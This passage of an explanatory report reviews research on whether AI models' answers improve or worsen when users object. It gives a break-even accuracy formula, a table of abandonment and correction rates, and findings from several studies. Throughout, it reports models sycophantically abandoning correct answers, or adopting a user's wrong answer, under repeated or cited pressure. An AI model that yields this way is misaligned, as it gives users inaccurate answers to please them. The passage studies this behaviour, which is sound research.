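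*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested a system that discusses the reasons for a decision with the user. Over-reliance was 0.47 with this system and 0.65 with ordinary explanations, possibly because the discussion made people think more for themselves. The AI was right only half the time, and according to the paper, the benefit may not carry over to a more accurate AI.

### Whether an AI's answer improves after an objection

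An AI that meets an objection can also reconsider its own answer. This helps if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, states the condition as a break-even accuracy:

Break-even accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after an objection, and the abandonment rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Objections improve the AI's accuracy on average if its first answers are less accurate than the break-even value. This is the cost rule with equal stakes, applied to the AI's changes of answer instead of the person's.

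Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" People normally object only when they disagree, so the table's last column applies the measured rates to disputes in which the AI is right 57 percent of the time, as in the pooled data. The table also includes two small models from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study that tested several kinds of objection.

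| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy at 57% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short replies | 8% | 12% | 59% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, full replies | 14% | 43% | 76% | +11 points |
| Qwen model in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | 42% | 13% | 23% | −19 points |
| Llama model in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | 43% | 14% | 25% | −19 points |

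The same objection can therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's. In Lee's experiment, the main difference was whether the model had enough tokens to work through the problem again. A limit of 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, often cut off its reasoning before it could find a mistake. The last column is only a rough guide, because disputed questions may be harder than those in these tests.

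Larger models differ in the same way. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested six of them on arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, mainly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any new work.

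Repeating an objection without adding information does little to correct a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 wrong answers that a small model had kept after one challenge. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected only three in response to further challenges. When the user supplied the right answer instead, the model corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the wording.

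Supplying an answer also influences a model when the answer is wrong. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a wrong answer lowered two models' accuracy by 32.9 and 12.6 points, although both had all the evidence they needed. Citations can make this worse. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that objections with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong, while simple objections produced the most from wrong to right.

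We can't distinguish these cases by counting how often a model keeps its original claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found that the share of replies abandoning the original claim ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for a small DeepSeek model. The lower figure is better only if the original claims were mostly right. *Who Flips?* (2026), which used more than 500,000 model calls, measured only how often models abandoned correct answers, so we can't tell from its results whether objections help overall.

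In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Lee therefore warns that training an AI only to keep its answers when challenged could make it worse at correcting itself. Lee altered a model's internal activity to make it keep its answers. This reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, leaving its accuracy unchanged. The model answered without any reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether the same trade-off would occur in a model that could check its work first.
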